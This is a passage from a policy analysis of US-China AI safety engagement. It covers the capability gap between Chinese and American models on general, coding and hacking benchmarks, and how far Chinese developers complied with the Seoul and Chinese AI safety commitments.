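The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for diplomacy but concedes that Beijing has a poor record of complying with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. That agreement is a better precedent, and it too dealt with conduct that is easy to hide. CNAS concludes that Washington should be vigilant and use talks to convey firm messages. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?* makes the more basic point that the United States has no credible way to seal itself off from what China does. Refusing to cooperate doesn't remove the risk, though it may avoid making concessions in return for a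 promise that Beijing won't keep.

Force Distance Times also predicted in March 2024 that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser restrictions on American technology. Beijing did try two months later at Geneva, where McGuire recounts that its diplomats complained about export controls, but so far there is little sign that it succeeded. The main relaxation, the H200 sales, was under way in January 2026, four months before the presidents agreed to open an AI dialogue, and controls tightened after the dialogue began. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license and that Chinese buyers had ordered few.

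*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the lack of orders to Beijing's concern that Washington could exploit Chinese AI systems' dependence on American chips. If so, offering chips would do less to win Beijing's cooperation than it once did. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge", so Chinese companies may want the chips even if their government discourages buying them.

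### What a signature is worth

Voluntary pledges are easy to sign, and critics think foreign governments give developers legitimacy in return. A Chinese developer that signs the same commitments as Google can tell a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi that it follows the international standard, whether or not it has changed its practices. That claim was of little use when Chinese models were far behind, because few foreign buyers wanted them, but it is more useful now that a buyer may see a Chinese model as a cheap substitute for an American one.

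Remler, a former State Department official, says several Chinese developers signed international commitments on biological weapons and then put few if any safeguards in place. His larger objection is to what China counts as AI safety. Its 2025 AI safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks, and earlier rules require models to reflect "core socialist values". He therefore regards Chinese AI governance mainly as a tool of political control, and he calls advocates of cooperation "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety. By his reasoning, a joint statement in favor of safe AI could lend foreign approval to censorship.

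Negotiators can reduce that danger by naming the specific risks they mean. Committing to test whether a model helps people make pathogens doesn't mean endorsing censorship. MacCarthy thinks China is ready for such specifics. He points to a report in which an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a body affiliated with China's internet regulator, assesses AI risks in much the same terms as Western documents do. A critic would answer that borrowing vocabulary is easy, so the report is weak evidence that China is ready.

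A pledge also gives outsiders something to check, and a signatory that releases an untested model risks embarrassment for breaking its word. This only works if somebody publishes the signatories' records, which the hosts of a summit may not want to do. R Street worries about this kind of incentive because the Treasury Department leads the American side of the AI talks, and financial officials may want deliverables to announce. A pledge that nobody checks is probably worse than none, because the company gets credit for it without the public learning whether it was kept.

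### The models as the threat

Remler's *Red Lines*, which CNAS published in June 2026, covers seven Chinese developers and treats their models as a threat in themselves. It describes two ways the models could harm the United States. The Chinese state can use them directly for military planning, surveillance, hacking or propaganda. The models can also spread abroad through open weights and low prices, along with their weaknesses and political slant.

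He relies partly on procurement records for the first route. They show the Chinese military adopting models, especially from Alibaba and DeepSeek. He adds that the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every Chinese organization to help with intelligence work. The Cairo Review said in 2025 that the leading Chinese labs have little or no connection to the military. Both accounts could be largely right, since an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help.

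Part of Remler's evidence for the second route comes from CAISI, which asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how often the answers contained party talking points. In Chinese, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 9.3%, and the version released four months later scored 25.7%. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. Remler concludes that the slant deepens with every new model, but the increase he cites comes from two versions of one DeepSeek model. Later in 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25% and an Alibaba model around 14%. Those scores show that the slant is common, but not that it is growing everywhere.

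Remler says that a foreign company can keep its data out of China by running a Chinese model on its own machines, but that the slant and the vulnerability to hijacking remain in the weights. ChinAI mentions a partial remedy, a version of R1 offered by the American search company Perplexity, which had trained it further to remove the censorship. Anyone with the weights can modify a model in this way, so criminals can also remove its refusals.

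If Remler is right about the Chinese state, some kinds of safety help could backfire. A model that resists hijacking and reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to a hospital, but also to an army or a censor. Helping a model better refuse requests for pathogen recipes carries much less of this risk. So an American lab might share methods for testing models for biological misuse and withhold its work on making agents dependable.

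The report is in some tension with the argument based on the American lead. Remler wants officials to measure what Chinese models can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous however good the American ones are. He thinks a wider gap would reduce some risks but eliminate none. He still favors tighter export controls because he thinks they slow Chinese progress in absolute terms. Bessent combined the two ideas in November 2026, when he said that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

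Most of Remler's recommendations involve studying Chinese models without contacting their makers. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work. Hospitals and banks could use the assessments to decide which models to avoid, but the assessments wouldn't stop a criminal from using a model he had already downloaded.

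### How closeness enters both sides

A simple formula brings the two cases together:

net value = *e* × *H* − *C*

*H* is the expected harm from Chinese models, *e* is the share of it that engagement prevents, and *C* is the strategic downside of engaging. If engagement has a 10% chance of bringing about a practice that would halve the harm, *e* is 5%.

The following numbers and their unit are invented. With a wide gap, let *H* be 20 and *C* be 0.5. With a narrow gap, Chinese models can do more damage and a small leak matters more, so let *H* be 80 and *C* be 3.

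| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Net value, wide gap | Net value, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 4.0 − 3 = 1.0 |
| 4% | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 3.2 − 3 = 0.2 |
| 2% | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 1.6 − 3 = −1.4 |

With these numbers, closeness makes engagement more worthwhile only if *e*, the effectiveness of engagement, is above about 4.2%, which is the rise in cost (2.5) divided by the rise in harm (60). At 5%, closeness doubles the value of engagement. At 4%, engagement is still worthwhile when the gap is narrow, but less so than when it is wide. At 2%, closeness turns a slightly bad bargain into a very bad one.

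The table holds *e* fixed as the gap narrows, but both camps would dispute that assumption. McGuire expects Beijing to be less cooperative when it thinks it can catch up. If *e* fell from 5% to 3%, the net value would drop from 0.5 to −0.6. Goldstein and Salib's footrace analogy suggests the opposite, since runners nearly level with each other have more reason to call off the race. If *e* rose from 2% to 5%, the net value would climb from −0.1 to 1.0.

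*H* also includes kinds of harm that engagement would affect differently. Engagement might reduce the harm that criminals do with open-weight models, but it will hardly stop the Chinese army from using them. If three quarters of *H* comes from deliberate use by the state, engagement has to prevent 20% of the rest to reach an overall *e* of 5%.

The formula also leaves out harm from American models, so if talks made American labs less anxious to hurry, *H* would not include the resulting reduction in harm. *C* is a loss to the United States, and other countries would count it differently. Britain, for example, has less of a lead to lose when a British institute tests a Chinese model with the model's developer.

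## How far behind the leading American models Chinese models are

Estimates of the capability gap in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, mostly because analysts use different methods.

### How to count a gap in months

Evaluators usually measure the gap by counting the months between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model to score as well on the same tests. DeepSeek released its flagship, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. In tests by CAISI (2026), it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

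Because two models rarely get exactly the same score, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), describes two ways to estimate how far a Chinese model is behind. The first compares it with the American models that scored just above and just below it, which gives a range. The second fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the time between the lines. Applied to the same scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first method gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months and the second gives 6.1 months.

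Both figures measure the backward gap, which is how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. The forward gap is how long Chinese labs will take to reach today's American level. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April, around March 2027. That is a forward gap of 11 months, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14. The backward gap was the same with or without Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3 scored well below it. A big jump by an American lab can therefore greatly increase the work left for its rivals without changing the backward gap.

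Most estimates combine many tests into one score. CAISI borrows a method from exam statistics, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, each 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460 points between them multiply the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

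The result still depends on which tests are included. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 96–97% against 92–95%. On mathematics alone, DeepSeek would appear to be at most two months behind, but these tests are too easy to separate the best models, several of which get nearly everything right. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

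### Government tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave each area equal weight and committed to the tests before seeing the results. The questions in two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. One of these was PortBench, which CAISI built. On the other, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%.

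DeepSeek's own tests give a much smaller gap. CAISI interpreted them as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months behind the frontier. A developer that advertises its scores has little reason to exaggerate its lag, so three months is a reasonable lower bound on how far V4 trails in overall ability.

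The gap looked smaller by July, when CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, released on June 16, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a gap of about six months. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which is about four months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model's coding ability significantly weaker than Opus 4.6's on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4.

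Scores also depend on small choices in how a test is set up. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the model's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5–10%. That drop is larger than the differences between most of the leading models on the same tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring hacking ability for longer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The low and high figures in the latest estimate come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a cyber range, a simulated company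 network that a model has to attack from beginning to end, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

DeepSeek V4 showed the same pattern more strongly. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main cyber range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for hacking. AISI regards the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

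### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40% less.

Moonshot published a table comparing K3 with other models on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The table included some demanding coding tests, so it is decent evidence that K3 was close to the frontier in coding. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry, so the table doesn't show how K3 compared on the abilities that worry governments most.

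Estimates of the gap based on two independent indexes were quite different. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 ranked third, above Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was 49 days old and Fable 5 was 37 days old, so the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness.

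The other index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks and accounts for their difficulty. scaling01 calculated K3's score on it from early results and got the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months mentioned above. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The index estimate was preliminary, but it deserves more weight as a measure of general ability because it covers a wider range of abilities, and because problems like FrontierMath's, whose answers aren't available in advance, are harder to prepare for.

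*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in hacking. ExploitBench gives models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and they have to build the most powerful attack they can from each. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

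The joint assessment doesn't convert these scores into a lag in months, though Uren took it to mean about six. As a rough check, the GLM-5.2 report lists a score of 57% on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview, which launched on April 7, so an American model had passed K3's level at least three months before K3 came out. Six months is plausible, but K3's overall hacking score is based on this one benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

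K3 did better on a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that K3 was strong on short, well-defined tasks, including browser exploitation, and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

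A gap in reliability protects less than a gap in what a model can do at all, because an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt on that simulated network is independent and succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one success, which is about the best American models' success rate in a single attempt. Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company, since the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

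### The figures since October

Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October 2026, is the strongest Chinese model with independent results. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a September model, on the Artificial Analysis index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Quiet Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?") by the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026).

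The size of the remaining American lead is less clear. She Zongming wrote in October that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. New American releases may have reopened the gap within weeks, or the two articles may be comparing different things. EconoTimes also cites a separate measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo took 177 days to match Fable 5, so American open-weight models also trail closed ones.

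The best recent evidence on dangerous capabilities is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new cyber ranges with stronger defenses, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. The result puts K3.1 Pro four months behind at launch, or five by the time Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen considerably.

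This result is surprising, given that Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro. The model might have done even better with that data. Or general skill at programming and planning may be enough to attack a network, in which case removing hacking data gives less protection than it seems to.

| Chinese model | Who measured it, and how | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's chosen tests, as read by CAISI | about 2 months |
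| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall ability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI, three cyber ranges | about 4 months |

None of these estimates covers Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or Tencent's Hy4, which both came out in November.

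Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap has therefore probably narrowed since 2025, but there is little sign that it kept narrowing in the second half of 2026.

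### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which test results to publish, and they prefer the ones their models do well on. They can also train hard for well-known tests, or accidentally include the questions in their training data (contamination). Any of these would explain why DeepSeek V4 did better on DeepSeek's tests than on CAISI's. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on CAISI's public set of hacking challenges, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6.

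Chinese labs are also stronger in some areas, such as coding, than in others. Coding is commercially valuable, and it is easy to train models on because a computer can check the answers automatically. An index made up mostly of coding and agent tasks will therefore show a smaller gap than one that includes hard mathematics or long attacks on a network.

Distillation may add to this unevenness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's weakness in hacking. American models answer ordinary coding questions freely but block many hacking requests, so a lab that trains on their answers could gain much more skill in coding than in hacking. Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own design. She Zongming points out that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defenses against copying, though Moonshot could have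 used data it had collected earlier.

The estimate also depends on when it is made. A backward gap is smallest on the day a new Chinese flagship comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Between late July and late October, Chinese labs released only smaller, faster models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. An estimate made in mid-October would have been almost three months larger than one made on the day K3 came out. The next wait may be longer. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on computing power could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, into 2027.

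Each score also has a margin of error. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval's width of 6.2 points equals more than five months of progress. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means very little.

Government testers make choices that can widen or narrow the measured gap. They ran the American closed models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. That is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers can't buy those versions. For a criminal, the practical gap between a filtered American model and a downloaded Chinese one is therefore smaller than the measured gap, and may not exist. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it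 did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic employees could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch, according to the system card that scaling01 cites. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and if they hold them back for as long, adding six weeks to the public gap would overstate the difference.

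Outsiders know little about how far ahead the internal models are. The best outside assessment so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

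The gap is largest in computing power. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese founders have put their lag in computing at about two years. Chinese models lag by much less, partly because repeating what others have done takes less computing than doing it first. But computing power limits how many copies of a model a company can run and how many experiments it can try. The computing lag is therefore a better guide to the forward gap than to the backward one, and a better guide to a country's total AI capacity than to the quality of its best model.

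### What a month is worth

A gap in months means more when progress is fast. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If Chinese models follow the same curve with a lag of *m* months, their time horizon is

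27 × 2^(−*m*/3.6) hours

| Lag | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| none | 27 hours |
| 2 months | 18.4 hours |
| 4 months | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 5.8 hours |

So an eight-month lag is the difference between a task of more than three working days and one of less than a day. This is an illustration, not a measurement. The LessWrong post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* notes that version 1.1 of METR's data included no Chinese models, and they might well follow a different curve on long tasks.

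The formula also shows why a shrinking lag in months can mislead. If the lag halves while progress doubles in speed, the gap in ability stays the same. For example, if time horizons double every seven months, the leader's time horizon is 2.2 times as long as that of a model eight months behind. If they double every 3.6 months, the leader's is also 2.2 times as long as that of a model four months behind.

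### Which gap matters for which argument

For the argument that harm crosses borders, the relevant gap is the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first downloadable model with that ability, which AISI calls the preparation time for defenders. Mythos Preview appeared on April 7 and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so defenders had about seven months, if Mythos 5 is no worse at hacking than Mythos Preview was. At least on AISI's ranges, the open-weight equivalent of Mythos that Mallaby feared now exists. Neither CAISI nor AISI expresses biological weapons ability in months, so there is no comparable figure for it.

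A ministry or company choosing a model cares about the best products it can buy and what they cost. For that choice, the low estimates of the gap are the relevant ones, because they come from indexes of everyday usefulness, on which the best Chinese models have come within weeks of American ones. The critics' worry about legitimacy also depends on this gap.

Arguments about the American lead depend on the best internal models and on computing power. An American lab deciding how long to delay a release has to compare its own models, including unreleased ones, with what its Chinese rivals could have by the end of the delay. Nobody outside the labs can measure that gap, and it could easily be larger than the four to eight months that independent tests of overall ability and hacking mostly show.

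The benefits and strategic risks of engagement therefore need separate values of *g*. The harm that engagement might prevent depends on how soon dangerous abilities reach downloadable models, which for hacking now takes about half a year. The strategic risk depends on a lead that is harder to see and probably longer, so critics who infer from Kimi's rankings that the American lead has almost gone are likely to overestimate the strategic harm a workshop or a shared test could do.

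## What Chinese companies promised in 2024 and how far they complied

Chinese developers have signed two sets of voluntary safety promises, one drawn up by foreign governments and the other by a Chinese industry body. Their conduct since then is some of the best evidence on whether public promises change what they do. Signing is easier for a company than disclosing what it has done to keep its word, and letting outsiders verify those steps is harder still.

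### Who signed

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Seoul Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists only one Chinese company, Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) writes that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He thinks their absence didn't necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

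MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined the commitments by February 7, 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's page for the commitments shows no update since that day.

The Chinese AI Safety Commitments followed on December 24, 2024, with 17 signatories. The English translation of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and lists MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu, so the list is easy to misread. Other signatories include Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Several others, such as China Mobile, are better known for products other than frontier models.

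| Developer | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No |

Moonshot is on neither published list of signatories. The Chinese list names only the "first companies to sign", so Moonshot could have joined that pledge later. But neither pledge is known to cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, the downloadable model that came closest to American models' hacking ability in independent tests. Moonshot nevertheless says it removed hacking data from that model's training, which suggests that a company can take a fairly demanding safety measure without signing a pledge.

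### What the two texts require

Both pledges are voluntary, and neither sets a penalty for breaking it. They overlap a good deal, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. They differ most in what a company has to do when a test goes badly.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Name a leader and set up specialized teams |
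| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Attack-test models before each release or update, with a focus on general reasoning and on uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Risk thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the definition and check whether a model has reached it | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Follow a process set in advance; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | No commitment |
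| Data security | No specific rule on training data or users' data | Detect tampering with training data; encrypt users' data and restrict access to it |
| Infrastructure security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Probe deployed systems for weaknesses and prepare for incidents |
| Open-weight release | No specific rule | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and report on carrying it out | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
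| Research | Prioritize research on societal risks | Study bias and uncontrollable behavior in agents and robots, and share the findings |

A company that signed the Seoul commitments has to say at what point a risk becomes intolerable and give specific examples. For instance, it might set its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It has then promised "not to develop or deploy" such a model "at all" if no safeguard can reliably prevent it from giving that guidance.

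The closest commitment in the Chinese text is a promise to define baselines. Signatories don't promise to publish them, and the text specifies no consequence if a model falls short of one. A Chinese signatory that found the same ability in its model could release it without clearly breaking any of the six commitments, as long as it could argue that its safety measures were "appropriate".

The two texts also cover testing for different harms. The Chinese text names fields in which paying customers will use a model, such as law, where bad advice mostly hurts the person who asked for it. Foreign governments worry more about models that help one person attack many others, which is the kind of risk the Seoul text covers. Singer suggests the red lines are missing because Beijing wants AI to boost growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to overregulate them.

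The Chinese text mentions open-weight releases, which the Seoul text does not, and has no exemption for commercial secrets. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that Seoul signatories may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. But the Seoul text names a document and a date, so anyone can check whether a company has published it, whereas it is much harder to tell whether a company has broken a general promise to be transparent.

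Another loophole in the Seoul text is that it applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this exempts a developer six months behind the frontier. The two governments presumably did not read it that way when they announced Zhipu as a signatory. Even on the strict reading, the exemption becomes harder to claim as a lab catches up, so being closer to the frontier increases what the Chinese signatories must do under a promise they have already made.

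The Chinese pledge may have more force than its wording suggests, because the state backs it. CAICT, which leads the alliance, belongs to the industry ministry. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge. Singer says these later became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore read a voluntary text as advance notice of regulation. However, this pledge contains no thresholds, so a regulation that copied it would not contain any either.

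### The frameworks that never came

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which began on February 10, 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the summit, so they could hardly have met the deadline, but Zhipu had almost nine months to write one.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written later in 2025, concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. Two other surveys from around that time support this. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, and its *Indicator Risk Governance* from November 2025 names safety frameworks for five American developers but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that had published such frameworks, none of them Chinese.

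All 12 companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul Commitments. The eight signatories missing from it are the three Chinese companies and IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. So 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had published a framework, or 71%, and none of the three Chinese ones had. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the 20 companies, the probability that all three Chinese companies would be among them is

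8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 ≈ 5%

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although three companies are a very small sample. Having few resources or being behind the frontier doesn't explain it well either, because Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42 published frameworks without being among the leading developers. Politics may have contributed. The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, a month before the framework was due, and this may have made Zhipu less inclined to satisfy foreign governments, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

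Western companies had broken safety promises before. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, that three of them had not yet given the institute that access.

A company can also publish a framework without being careful. xAI has published one, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave it a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and Mistral. A missing framework shows that a company broke a specific promise, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the company's models are.

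### What companies told CAICT

CAICT soon followed up on the Chinese pledge. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT asked signatories to report by March 15, 2025, on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. The Seoul text includes no comparable request for companies to report to an organization, although reporting to CAICT does not automatically make the information public.

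A reader commented on the AI Frontiers article that DeepSeek and other major companies had publicly disclosed in July 2025, through CAICT, how they had implemented the commitments. If so, they met the second standard for the Chinese pledge seven months after signing it. That would not fulfil Zhipu's or MiniMax's Seoul obligations, since a company can report fully on the six Chinese commitments without setting any thresholds.

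Companies may also have done safety work that they haven't disclosed. In September 2025, DigiTimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek published neither the evaluation's scope nor its results. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit called AI Governance Exchange, contrasted this with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. Experts quoted in the report thought Chinese companies were discreet because Beijing is alert to AI risks and the companies don't want to damage market confidence. If that is right, foreigners who judge Chinese labs by their publications will underestimate how much the labs test. But outsiders can't check an unpublished evaluation or learn from it.

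### The expanded text of July 2025

On July 26, 2025, CAICT and several research institutions presented a longer version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They did so on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CAICT's announcement, reposted by the Chinese security site Secrss, includes the full text.

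The new version has a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, under which companies would share their experience of identifying and reducing risks. The sixth commitment now covers the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which is closer to the concerns behind the Seoul text. However, it no longer mentions uncontrollable behavior in agents and robots, which companies were supposed to study under the 2024 version. The new version still has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a model.

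AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from this second round and treated that as a bad sign. The reader who commented on the article called this highly misleading, saying the second round was only a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet.

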